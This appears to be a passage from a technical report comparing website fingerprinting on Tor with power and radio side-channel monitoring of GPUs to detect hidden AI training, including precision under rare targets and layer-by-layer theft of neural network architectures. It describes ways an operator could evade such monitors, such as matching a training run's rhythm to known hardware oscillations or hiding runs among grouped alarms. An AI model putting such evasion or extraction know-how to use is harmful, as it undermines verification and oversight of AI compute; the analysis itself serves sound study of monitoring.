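The reason is that "other" is a single, large class. It made up a third of the open-world data, so a classifier that always answered "other" would be right about a third of the time, while guessing at random among 100 sites is right 1% of the time. As an invented example, suppose a classifier is right on 72% of visits to monitored sites and 96% of visits to other sites. On 10,000 monitored visits and 5,000 visits to other sites, its accuracy is 80%. With 90,000 visits to other sites, its accuracy would rise to 93.6%, but always answering "other" would give 90%.

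Adding an "other" class does not always raise accuracy. Shusterman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel*, tested an earlier version of the attack with the same numbers of visits. In Firefox on Linux, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 87.4% in the open world, but in Chrome on Linux it fell from 91.4% to 86.4%. Accuracy rises only if success on the "other" class outweighs the losses on monitored sites. Comparing closed-world and open-world accuracy is therefore of little use unless the paper also reports recall and the false-positive rate.

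### Tests on real Tor traffic

An automated browser that loads one home page at a time is a poor model of a Tor user. But the site a real user visits isn't visible at the guard relay, so nobody can check a classifier's answers there. Cherubin and colleagues instead collected traces at an exit relay, where the site's domain name is visible but the user's identity isn't. In one week of July 2020, they collected 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites. They had the classifier predict the site for each trace, then trained it on the true answer so that it could adapt as sites changed.

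"Online Website Fingerprinting: Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Attacks on Tor in the Real World" reports accuracy above 95% when monitoring five popular sites, below 80% with 25 sites, and about 60% with the 100 most visited. It concludes that an attack on more than a few sites at once is probably infeasible.

It is also unclear whether the 95% figure includes visits to unmonitored sites. If it does, a classifier that always answered "unmonitored" would probably score well when only five sites are monitored. If it doesn't, the figure leaves out false alarms. When the task was only to separate monitored from unmonitored visits, the paper's text gives an average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) of 0.82 for five popular sites, but its chart shows 0.67.

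Accuracy also varied widely between sites. Of the 95 sites from the top-100 list that appeared during the week, the classifier missed less than a quarter of the visits to 45, but more than 90% of the visits to six. Cherubin and colleagues also drew up a list of 1,000 sites at all levels of popularity, of which 307 appeared. Average accuracy was again about 60%, yet the classifier missed more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of those 307 sites. A single site had pulled up the average with over 15,000 visits, which may have been Tor Browser checking for updates.

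A separate experiment in April 2021 compared automated with genuine training data. The classifier had to separate visits to five monitored sites from more than a million other traces. Its average precision was 0.03 when trained on automated visits and 0.52 when trained on genuine traffic. Starting with automated visits and then adding genuine ones gave no improvement over genuine traffic alone. These figures are for the best of ten randomly chosen lists of five sites. Even among the best six lists, average precision with genuine training data ranged from 0.02 to 0.52, so the choice of targets mattered about as much as the source of the training data.

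To protect users, Cherubin and colleagues classified real traffic at the exit rather than at a guard, where an attacker would have to work. They tested how this choice affected accuracy using their own automated visits to 50 sites. A classifier trained at the exit was 76.2% accurate there and 65.1% accurate at the guard.

Other researchers could not reuse the data because the team never stored the traces. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) therefore introduced GTT23, a dataset that can be shared. Over 13 weeks in 2023, the researchers used eight exit relays to record 13.9 million circuits, which are paths through three Tor relays. Tor Browser uses a separate circuit for each site. The researchers replaced the domain names with irreversible codes.

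GTT23 shows how little the earlier data resembled real use. Almost all of the 28 earlier datasets that Jansen and colleagues surveyed came from automated browsers. The GTT23 relays recorded at most a fifth of their eligible circuits, but these still led to 1.14 million domains, 80% of which appeared only once. The median circuit carried 25 cells, enough for about 10 kilobytes, while more than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes, so most circuits did not carry a complete page. Visits to the same domain also varied more in length than they did in two recent automated collections.

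Exit traces differ somewhat from what an observer near the user would see. The same three researchers developed a way to adjust for this difference in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (2024). Their results suggest that a real attacker would be much less accurate than experiments on automated data had indicated. The choice of classifier may explain part of the gap, since Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that Var-CNN did better on GTT23 than the network from *Deep Fingerprinting*.

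### A more favourable result in 2026

Shadbeh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March 2026. They ran a guard relay and used the traffic of real users as the unmonitored set. They did not record addresses or destinations, so some of those users could have visited monitored pages. To make that unlikely, they chose 103 monitored pages from sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular. They visited these pages with automated browsers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom.

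The network from *Deep Fingerprinting*, trained on the Australian visits and tested on the Canadian ones, had a recall of 92.2%. Its precision was 95.6% with ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one. The table gives F1 at that ratio for this network and four other classifiers.

| Classifier | Older laboratory data | Trained on Australia, tested on Canada | Trained and tested on both | One network, six months after training |
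|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 | 0.547 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.685 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 | 0.653 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 | 0.754 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 | 0.622 |

The two classifiers with the best laboratory scores were useless on a new network. They rely heavily on packet timing, and a round trip to the guard took 223 milliseconds from Australia but only 68 from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting, which doesn't use timing, performed almost as well on the new network. Training on both networks removed the problem for all five classifiers, much as training on several GPU models did for Rahman and Tajdari. Robust Fingerprinting failed on the new network but held up best over six months, so success against one kind of change doesn't predict success against another.

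Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results are much better than those of Cherubin and colleagues. The earlier classifier was trained on exit traces but used at the guard, some of its classes had as few as ten training traces, and it had to recognise a whole domain instead of one page. They cannot tell which reason matters most, because the earlier data no longer exist. The third reason is debatable, since Panchenko and colleagues had found whole sites easier to recognise than single pages.

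Another difference between the studies is that in the 2026 test, the false alarms came from real users, but every monitored visit came from an automated browser much like the one that supplied the training data. The measured recall may therefore be too high for people who click around, open inner pages or leave before a page has loaded. The classifier could also reduce its false alarms by learning to tell automated visits from human ones. Shadbeh and colleagues trimmed both ends of each trace to remove artefacts of automation, but some could remain in the middle. A test on monitored visits by volunteers would help show whether automation affected the results.

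They also kept only about 1% of the circuits they observed, mainly because the others carried too little data for a monitored page. A real observer could discard these circuits too, so the filtering is legitimate, but the ten-to-one ratio applies only to the traffic that is left.

### How far apart are the two sides?

Even among the critics, Cherubin and colleagues consider fingerprinting a real concern for certain sites, and for an observer who cares about only a few of them. Researchers who take the attack more seriously have mostly moved towards the same narrower problem. *Deep Fingerprinting* suggests that an observer could shorten the list of candidate sites using what is known about a person, for example by leaving out sites in languages the person does not read. Wang proposed in 2020 that researchers optimise for precision and state how rare monitored visits are, and Shadbeh and colleagues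 follow this advice.

An observer may also be able to use more than one page load. In *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore*, Mitseva and Panchenko (2024) point out that people often visit several pages of a site in a row, and that earlier attacks ignored this information.

Since 2023, Tor has had a feature called Conflux that can split a page load between two paths. A guard on one path carries only part of the traffic, and in Shadbeh and colleagues' test the F1 of Deep Fingerprinting fell from 0.939 to 0.379. However, a guard with a faster connection than other guards carries more of each page. An advantage of 128 milliseconds raised the recall of Robust Fingerprinting from 52.2% to 88.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

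On this evidence, an observer at a well-placed guard is a serious threat when looking for a few particular pages. No test on genuine traffic has shown that an observer can identify most of the sites that most users visit.

### Websites and workloads compared

Identifying a neural network's architecture differs from website fingerprinting mainly in scale. There are far fewer popular architectures than websites, so an attacker's list can cover a larger share of them, but new ones keep appearing. A verifier who only needs to know whether a GPU is training a model has two or three classes to distinguish, but "not training" is a very broad one. *Deep Fingerprinting* used 20,000 sites in training to represent the rest of the web, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's dataset had about 60 workloads. GPU workloads may be less varied than websites, but this would have to be measured. Until then, the low false-positive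 rates of workload classifiers are open to the same doubt as those of early website classifiers with small unmonitored sets.

Change over time makes fingerprinting harder in both fields. Websites change whenever someone edits a page, and even the best classifier in the table lost more than a fifth of its F1 in six months. Jobs on the Summit supercomputer also became harder to identify within months. The signs of a training workload should last longer, but new chips and software can change how they look in a power trace. Testing a classifier on recordings made months after its training data would be an easy precaution.

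Overlapping activity is probably a more serious problem on a GPU than on Tor. A guard can separate a user's tabs by their circuits, and without this information, the F1 of Deep Fingerprinting on the new network fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. A current sensor has no equivalent of a circuit number, so if two jobs share a GPU, it measures their combined current. A meter for a whole building measures the combined power draw of thousands of GPUs. However, large training runs usually have their GPUs to themselves, so a sensor on a single GPU is more useful for them than for small jobs.

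Seeing only part of the activity, by contrast, should do less harm. Under Conflux, a guard may miss the start of a page load, which is the most informative part. But the GPUs in a training run mostly repeat the same steps and do similar work, so a short recording from one GPU can represent the rest of the run.

Natural traces, at least reliably labeled ones, are much harder to obtain for workloads than for website visits. Anyone who runs an exit relay can see which domains real users visit, but only a GPU's operator and its customers know what a job does, and an operator with something to hide could mislabel the job. Gargiulo and Kulp, like Rahman and Tajdari, ran all their workloads themselves. When website researchers relied on their own automated visits, average precision fell from 0.52 to 0.03, which is a good reason to be cautious about how workload classifiers would perform on customers'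 jobs.

A verifier could partly solve this problem by adapting Shadbeh and colleagues' method. It would record unlabelled traces in a working data centre, treat them as "not training", and add known training runs of its own. This works only if training is rare in the unlabelled traces, just as visits to 103 obscure pages were rare on Tor. The method would therefore suit a cluster that serves only finished models better than one that runs a mixture of jobs. The verifier would need independent assurance that the cluster served only finished models. Cloud providers would be the obvious source of the recordings.

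Someone who wants to avoid detection has more freedom on a GPU than on Tor, because a GPU operator can keep a disguise secret and change it after every inspection. Tor users mostly depend on defences built into shared software, which an observer can also install. *WFDefProxy* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that the attacker knows the defence and its settings. This knowledge can be decisive. WTF-PAD, which adds dummy packets to fill gaps in the traffic, held an older attack to 16.0% accuracy, but the network from *Deep Fingerprinting* reached 90.7% after training on traffic with the same padding.

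Stronger defences give the traffic a standard shape. Holland and Hopper send each burst of data at a fixed starting rate that then declines on a set schedule, with dummy packets to fill the gaps. This reduced the accuracy of the best attack to 25.4% on 95 sites and its F1 to 0.135 in the open world, but added about 80% more data and a small delay. Tamaraw goes further by sending packets at constant rates. Gong and colleagues built a working version and found that pages took 21% longer to load, while earlier simulations had predicted 51% to 242%. Tor's developers hesitate to impose such overhead on volunteers and users. An operator who wants to hide a valuable training run could well accept a similar slowdown. Estimates of a disguise's overhead should come from working versions as well as simulations.

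The comparison between website fingerprinting and training detection is weakest in what the labels mean. The observer chooses which sites to monitor, and their traffic need not have anything in common, so a classifier trained to recognise ten banned news sites cannot recognise an eleventh. Training runs have something in common, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could label language models it had never seen. The trouble website classifiers have with long lists of sites is therefore no reason to expect a training detector to fail on new models. Their false alarms are more relevant, because unmonitored sites, like workloads other than training, have no common pattern to learn. Kimpson's second forest, which mistook prompt reading for training, made the same kind of mistake as a website classifier that flags an unfamiliar site as a monitored one.

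## How far can an alarm be trusted when the target is rare?

Someone who has to act on an alarm needs to know the classifier's precision, the fraction of its alarms that are correct. When the target is rare, precision can be low even if the false-positive and false-negative rates are both low.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Among all the windows a verifier examines, a share bR are training windows that the classifier flags, and a share (1 − b)F are other windows that it flags. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

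precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that a training workload is flagged into the probability that a flagged workload is training. The table applies it to the 98.90% recall and 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari report.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags per 100,000 windows | False flags per 100,000 windows | Precision |
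|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| One in 100 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| One in 1,000 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

The base rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how common hidden training would be under an agreement. The paper's precision of 97.39% implies that about 54% of its test windows were training, which is close to the base rate in the top row.

A flag multiplies the odds that a window contains training by R/F, about 32 here, so more than half of the flags are false whenever training makes up less than about 3% of the windows. Better recall would barely improve precision. With one training window in 1,000, perfect recall would raise precision from 3.1% to 3.2%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 6.1%.

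The same correction applies to the probability a classifier assigns to a window. Rahman and Tajdari call their classifier's probabilities calibrated, but they weighted the examples it learned from so that both classes counted equally. If 0.9 is the correct probability when half the windows come from training workloads, the odds are 9 to 1. When only one window in 1,000 comes from training, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability below 1%.

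The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the target is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to the detection of computer break-ins. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

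Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one innocent record in 100,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about alarms well before that point. An earlier evaluation had found low false-alarm rates, but Axelsson noted that the developers had seen training data very similar to the test data, which is much the same objection as the one to closed-world tests.

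The false-positive rate depends on the test data as well as the classifier, because it is an average over the non-targets in the test, weighted by how common each kind was. Suppose that prompt reading makes up 10% of the non-training work in a data centre and the classifier labels all of it "training", as one of the forests that Kimpson tried did. If the rate on everything else stays at 3.06%, the overall rate rises to about 12.8%. When one window in 100 is training, this reduces precision from 25% to 7%. Precision calculated from the published rate is therefore too high if the real workloads include kinds that the classifier handles badly.

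### Non-targets per target

Website fingerprinting researchers usually state rarity as a ratio. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, defines r as the number of visits to unmonitored pages for each visit to a monitored one, so the base rate is 1/(1 + r). The precision at that ratio, called r-precision, is

π_r = R_TP / (R_TP + R_WP + r·R_FP)

R_TP is the share of monitored visits that the classifier labels correctly, and R_FP is the false-positive rate. The extra term, R_WP, is the share of monitored visits that the classifier labels as a different monitored page. Wang does not count these as false positives, because the user did visit a monitored page, but anyone who acts on the label will be acting on a mistake.

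Counting wrong names matters most when targets are common. Suppose a classifier names 90% of target networks correctly, gives 5% the name of another target, and flags 1% of non-targets (the numbers are invented). With one non-target per target (r = 1), precision is 94%, and leaving out the wrong names would raise it to 99%. At r = 1,000, precision is about 8% either way, because alarms from non-targets far outnumber all others. A detector with a single target, such as "training", has no wrong names to count.

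Wang tested six earlier attacks on 100 monitored pages and 50,000 unmonitored ones. At r = 1,000, the best precision among the unmodified attacks was 1.4% according to the abstract, although a table lists 3.6% for an attack tested on a tenth of the data. Wang then made the classifiers reject a visit if another page matched it almost as well as the best match. With this rule, the k-fingerprinting attack raised no false alarms on the 50,000 unmonitored pages but correctly identified only 32% of the monitored visits.

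Wang saw no false alarms in 50,000 visits. Wang then calculated how high the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be, and reported a precision of at least 78% rather than 100%. Even 78% may be somewhat too high, because Wang seems to have chosen the rejection threshold using results from the same visits.

At least one side-channel study of AI systems, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), also takes rarity into account. It tested whether someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a language model could tell what the conversation was about. The target was questions about whether money laundering is legal, in 100 wordings, and the non-targets were 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifiers used the sizes and timing of the reply's packets.

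McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. With the threshold set to catch 20% of the targets, precision was 100% for 17 of the 28 language models. With the threshold set to catch half of the targets, precision stayed at 100% for eight models and fell to 10.5% for four others.

A single error can explain the fall to 10.5%, because one false alarm among about 2,343 unrelated questions would result in that precision. That number is a fifth of the collection, so it is probably the size of the test set. If so, a precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,343 questions, which is too few to show much about performance at a ratio of 10,000 to one.

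By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 2,343 questions without a false alarm, the limit is 0.13%. At that false-alarm rate and 20% recall, precision would be only 1.5%. Establishing a precision of 90% would take about 1.35 million unrelated questions without a false alarm. Repeating the test on other random splits would narrow the range somewhat, but every split would draw on the same 11,716 questions.

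The signal is clearly strong, and stating the ratio is better practice than reporting accuracy alone. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that the projections extrapolate from the test set and that real traffic may differ. It likely does, because people also paste in long documents and ask for code, while all the non-targets in the test were short questions.

### What more observation can repair

A verifier can wait for several flagged windows before raising an alarm. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier made its errors independently, requiring flags on three separate windows of the same job would cut the false-positive rate to 0.0306³, or about 0.003%, while recall would still be 97%. If one job in 1,000 were a training job, precision would rise from 3% to 97%.

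This works only for random errors, such as those caused by noise or by where a window happens to start. An error is systematic if the same work produces it every time. Suppose a share s of the non-training jobs resembles training so closely that the classifier flags every window, and it flags windows of the other jobs independently at a rate f. After n windows, the false-positive rate for jobs is

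F_n = s + (1 − s)fⁿ

The second part soon vanishes as the verifier keeps watching, but s remains. If s is 1% and one job in 1,000 is training, precision cannot exceed about 9%. Prompt reading caused a systematic error of this kind in Kimpson's forest.

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many of their errors were not random either. When they lengthened the windows from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0%. If noise were the main cause, a window eight times as long should have averaged out most of it, and the errors should have nearly disappeared. A breakdown of the errors by workload would confirm or rule this out, but the paper does not include one.

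Observers of web traffic face the same difficulty. Wang simulated an observer who watches 1,000 of a user's page loads to find out whether the user ever visits a particular page. If the user visited it about twice, the observer detected this 70% of the time, while wrongly accusing about 1% of other users. With 2,000 page loads, the detection rate rose to 86%. But the simulation seems to draw each page load independently, whereas real people return to the same sites. Someone whose favourite site resembles the monitored page would trigger a false alarm on every visit.

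Combining windows can even make an alarm certain when each window only slightly resembles the target. Kimpson and colleagues, using simulated data-centre power, compare each five-minute window with 5,000 windows that contain no large training run. If a share p of those windows score at least as high as the new one, the new window gets a factor of 1/(2√p). The detector multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A share of 1% gives a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

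If the windows are independent and there is no large training run, the chance that the detector's score reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the detector raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

Suppose a permitted job scores slightly high in every window, with p at 4%. Each window multiplies the product by 2.5, so it passes 1,000 at the eighth window, after 40 minutes. The guarantee does not cover this case because the windows are not independent draws from the comparison set. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulation, and recommend calibrating the detector on that facility's own power readings.

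They also found a possible cause of such alarms in real hardware. The power-management system of an A100 GPU produces a slow oscillation of its own, at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, whenever the load varies. They suggest keeping a list of known oscillations for each facility, as physicists searching for gravitational waves do for their instruments. But an operator who knew what was on the list could adjust the rhythm of a training run to match one of the oscillations.

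### Alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that seems harmless on one GPU can be unmanageable on many. Kimpson's monitor, which compares new recordings with recordings of declared work, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single GPU. If that rate carried over to 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, would raise almost 37,000 an hour if it classified every GPU every 30 seconds and each flag counted as an alarm.

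One alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence to estimate a rate with any confidence. The rule of three also works for time, so after T hours without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T per hour. To show that a monitor raises at most one false alarm a year per GPU, a verifier would need about 26,000 hours without a false alarm. A single false alarm during the test would raise the requirement to about 42,000 hours. Even at that rate, one a year per GPU, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27 false alarms a day.

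Collecting the 26,000 hours of observation would take three years on one GPU but only 11 days on 100 GPUs, which is practical. The 100 GPUs should not all run the same few jobs, though, because the limit applies only to the mixture of work that the verifier observed. Observing 26,000 hours of text generation, for example, would not show how often prompt reading sets off the monitor.

The number of alarms can also overstate the work needed to investigate them. If an operator starts serving a new language model and its activity resembles training, thousands of GPUs may trigger alarms within minutes. One investigation could explain most of these alarms, as long as the verifier can establish that the GPUs are all running the same job. Systematic errors can therefore be easier to investigate than random ones, because one investigation can cover many alarms, even though more observation does not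 remove the errors. But if the verifier dismisses the whole group after checking a few GPUs, an operator could hide a training run among the others.

### Making rare alarms useful

An alarm need not be conclusive if it is easy to check. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation rather than directly to an accusation. At a precision of 3%, a verifier would investigate about 32 alarms for each real case. That may be acceptable if each check means examining a job's records, but probably not if it means sending inspectors.

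A follow-up check improves the odds that an alarm is real in the same way as the original flag. Suppose the check confirms 95% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If 3% of the original alarms were real, about three quarters of the confirmed ones would be. This assumes that the check does not tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. A similar classifier run on the same power trace probably would.

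The same condition applies to combining several signals. Rahman and Tajdari recommend monitoring the GPU, the cluster and the whole facility, and Gargiulo and Kulp propose using an external coil alongside the GPU's own counters. In a test on a desktop computer, the parts of the machine other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts under four of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. A smart plug at the wall recorded this difference, which the GPU's counters missed.

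Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator would have to fool every layer at once. That is true if an alarm from any one layer is enough, but then each layer adds its own false alarms. Two independent layers that each have a false-positive rate of 3.06% would have a combined rate of 6.0%. If the verifier requires both layers to raise an alarm, the rate drops to 0.09%, but an operator then needs to fool only one of them.

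False alarms from two side channels may not be independent. Processing a prompt affects both the GPU's counters and its supply current, so it may well look like training in both. Wang found no false alarm shared by all five website classifiers in 50,000 unmonitored visits, but the classifiers all used the same packet data, so a page that closely resembled a monitored one could still have caused a false alarm in all of them.

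It also helps to look where the target is more common. Wang gives the example of someone who knows that one of 100 page loads was a visit to a monitored page, perhaps because they know when a leak occurred. Picking the best-matching load found the right one 80% of the time. If an employee's tip pointed to a cluster where one in ten windows was a training window, the precision of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be 78%, assuming its error rates held there.

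An agreement that limits only large or undeclared training runs would permit most of the training that is already common in many data centres. The target would then be the prohibited runs, which could still be rare, and a classifier that only recognises training could not tell them from permitted ones. Such a classifier is better suited to a cluster whose operator has promised to do no training at all. Training may be very rare there too, so the verifier would still need a low false-positive rate or an easy way to check alarms.

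## Does recovering a network layer by layer avoid the need for a list of models?

Recovering a network layer by layer only partly avoids the need for a list. An attacker can reconstruct an architecture that isn't on any list of models, but still needs a list of the layers the network might contain, their possible settings and the software that might run them.

An attacker who recovers a network layer by layer splits the trace into layers, identifies the type of each, estimates its settings (such as the number and size of its filters) and puts the results together in order. This method is appealing because a classifier that labels one layer at a time needs only five labels for five types of layer. No list of models could cover every arrangement of 100 such layers, since there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, of them.

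### From signal to architecture

Maia and colleagues built an early layer-by-layer method for large networks, using the magnetic field measured at a GPU's power cable. The signal has about 47,000 readings a second, and a recurrent network labels each one with the operation that produced it. Neighbouring readings with the same label become one step, such as a convolution or an activation. Simple rules then remove implausible results, such as an activation that lasts longer than the convolution before it. Small neural networks estimate each step's settings from the level and duration of its signal.

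The estimates usually contradict one another, because the output of each layer has to fit the input of the next. Maia and colleagues therefore look for the whole numbers x_i that minimise

Σ_i (x_i − x_i*)²

where x_i* are the first estimates, subject to the rule that adjacent layers fit. If the first estimates give one layer 61 output channels and the next layer 67 input channels (the numbers are invented), the optimisation sets both to 64.

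Maia and colleagues trained the system on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. It labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly and recovered the whole sequence of steps without a mistake for 40 of the 64 networks. Most of the test networks came from the same random generator as much of the training data. However, the researchers also reconstructed four small, little-used networks for reading handwritten digits, which they had downloaded. Images designed to fool the reconstructions fooled the original networks 80% to 99.9% of the time, about as often as images designed with the exact architectures. This is indirect evidence that the system can work on networks from outside the generator.

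### ModelSpy

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) presented ModelSpy, which works from several metres away. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock, constantly emit radio waves whose strength varies as a neural network reads and writes memory. An antenna and receiver small enough to fit in a backpack pick up the signal near 5 GHz, even through a wall. Noise removal leaves 10,000 readings a second, so an average recording of 0.12 seconds contained only about 1,200 readings.

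Labelling radio recordings is laborious because the receiver and the GPU run on different clocks. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained their neural network first on the GPU's own log of its memory traffic, which they could label automatically, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings. With both stages, the network labelled 97.6% of readings correctly, compared with 92.5% without the first stage, and 94.0% of the estimated settings were right.

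The study covers 141,000 inference trials on five consumer GPUs. Of these, 115,000 supplied memory logs and 13,000 supplied radio recordings for training. The test used the remaining 13,000, which came from 260 architectures that were not in the neural network's training data.

The 260 test architectures were new only in a limited sense. Xiao and colleagues drew them at random from a collection of 2,820 that they had generated, some by adding, removing or changing layers in AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, and others by combining layers at random. A test network could therefore differ from a training network by only a few layers, and the test was not designed to include unfamiliar layer types. Leaving every VGG variant out of training would have made the test harder but still fair, because other networks in the collection contain the same kinds of layer.

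Xiao and colleagues also reconstructed a Vision Transformer, an image network outside the four families they name, although the training data did include random transformers. On one image dataset, attacks designed with the reconstruction succeeded 59% of the time, the same rate as attacks designed with the true architecture.

Unfamiliar hardware caused much larger losses. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one GPU and tested on another of the same generation, they labelled an average of 91.6% of readings correctly for NVIDIA's 30 series and 85.5% for its 40 series. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its chart shows the correct order.) Across generations the average was 70.5%, and the worst pair scored 60.3%. Maia and colleagues found a similar range when they trained on five GPUs and tested on a sixth, from 61.3% on the oldest card to 93.9% on one that closely resembled two of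 the training cards.

Software mattered about as much. Training on PyTorch and testing on TensorFlow gave 66.9%, and the reverse gave 82.8%. Training on both frameworks raised the figures to 95.0% and 97.5%. It had a similar effect in the *InferNet* study of whole-model classifiers.

### How small errors add up

The 97.6% is measured over readings rather than layers, and the slowest layers produce most of the readings. In Maia and colleagues' main test, convolutions accounted for 75% of the readings but no more than about a third of the steps. The system identified almost all of the convolution readings but only 51% of those from the sigmoid, a common activation function. A few misclassified readings in the middle of a long convolution can also make it look like two convolutions with a nonexistent layer between them.

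Edit distance is a better measure. It is the number of layers someone would have to add, remove or relabel to correct the result, divided by the true number of layers. ModelSpy averaged 0.14 overall and 0.20 on variants of ResNet-101. The test networks averaged about 150 layers, apparently counting activations and other small steps, so a distance of 0.14 means roughly 21 corrections.

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) recovered image networks from a processor's built-in energy meter, read 1,000 times a second. In its results, the two measures are only loosely related. Similarity in the table is one minus the edit distance.

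| Test | Readings labelled correctly | Similarity of the layer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, full method | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| The same, smaller training set and one component removed | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| The same, full method on a different processor | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, full method under heavy background load | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| Maia and colleagues | 96.8% | 88.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 97.6% | 86% |

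When the first column falls by one percentage point, the second can fall by more than 20. Xiao and colleagues do not report edit distances for unfamiliar GPUs, but with 70.5% of readings classified correctly, the recovered sequences were probably poor.

If a method gets each layer right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n layers right with probability pⁿ. At 97% per layer, it recovers a 50-layer network entirely correctly 22% of the time, and a 150-layer network only 1% of the time. To recover all 50 layers in nine cases out of ten, it would need 99.8% per layer. If it also had to recover each layer's settings, and got them right 94% of the time, its chance of recovering the whole 50-layer network would fall from 22% to about 1%.

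Real errors are not independent. Maia and colleagues' test networks averaged 89 steps, so at their 96.8% accuracy, independent errors would have left only about one network in 18 without a mistake. (This estimate is rough because the 96.8% applies to readings and the networks varied in length.) But 40 of the 64 reconstructions were perfect. The average edit distance over all 64 was 0.118, so the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, which is quite bad. An attacker with a single reconstruction would need some way to tell whether it was exact.

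A rough copy of a network is often good enough for designing attacks. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, attacks designed with rough copies had success rates within four percentage points of those designed with the exact architecture. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a reconstruction has the original's architecture, because different networks can perform equally well. ModelSpy's reconstructions of four image networks, once trained, came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, and Maia and colleagues' reconstructed AlexNet reached 85%, compared with 82% for the original.

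### A list of parts

Layer-by-layer recovery still makes a closed-world assumption, but about layers rather than whole models, so it mislabels an unfamiliar layer as a familiar one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSpy can identify a new architecture only if its layer types and settings appear in the training data.

A method that infers the number of filters from the number of multiplications, and is designed only for ordinary convolutions, would misidentify the depthwise convolutions in MobileNetV2. A depthwise convolution applies a separate filter to each channel. With 96 channels and 3×3 filters, it needs 9 × 96 = 864 multiplications for each position in the image. A single filter in an ordinary convolution needs the same number, because it covers all 96 channels. The method would therefore infer that the layer has one filter, and so one output channel instead of 96.

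The mistake then spreads to the next layer. Suppose that layer has 96 input channels and 24 filters of size 1×1, which take 96 × 24 = 2,304 multiplications per position. A method that had wrongly inferred a single input channel would infer 2,304 filters instead of 24. Even a perfect count of the multiplications would not prevent this error.

DeepTheft infers the number of filters in this way and assumes that every convolution is ordinary. It also rounds the number to a power of two. This would change the figures in the example but could never produce the correct 96 and 24, which are not powers of two.

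Forcing the layers to fit together does not solve the problem. Maia and colleagues' optimisation always returns a valid network, even when the true layer is missing from the list, so a plausible result may still be wrong. If the estimates need large changes to fit, that might be a useful warning. Another remedy would be to apply the rejection methods described earlier to single layers instead of whole traces, so that marking one layer "unknown" would leave the rest of the network readable.

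Extending the list also helps. Horváth and colleagues showed in their review how easily a 1×4 filter can be mistaken for a 2×2 one, but they could tell a 3×4 filter from a 4×3 filter, although both need the same number of multiplications.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) uses no trained classifier, which makes it easier to extend. It targets Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks outside data centres. The attack runs every candidate for the first layer on the chip, compares each trace with the victim's, and keeps the best match. It then fixes that layer and tries every candidate for the second. With 5,528 candidates per layer, a 50-layer network takes about 276,000 trials, whereas a classifier for all combinations of just two layers would need about 30 million classes. The paper reports 99.91% accuracy on networks that include ResNet-50.

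The 5,528 candidates are still a list, but the list includes depthwise convolutions and can grow without retraining. A wrong match at one layer also gives the candidates for every later layer the wrong input. The attacker must be able to run test networks on the same hardware, which is plausible for someone who owns the device but much less so for a verifier monitoring an operator's busy GPUs.

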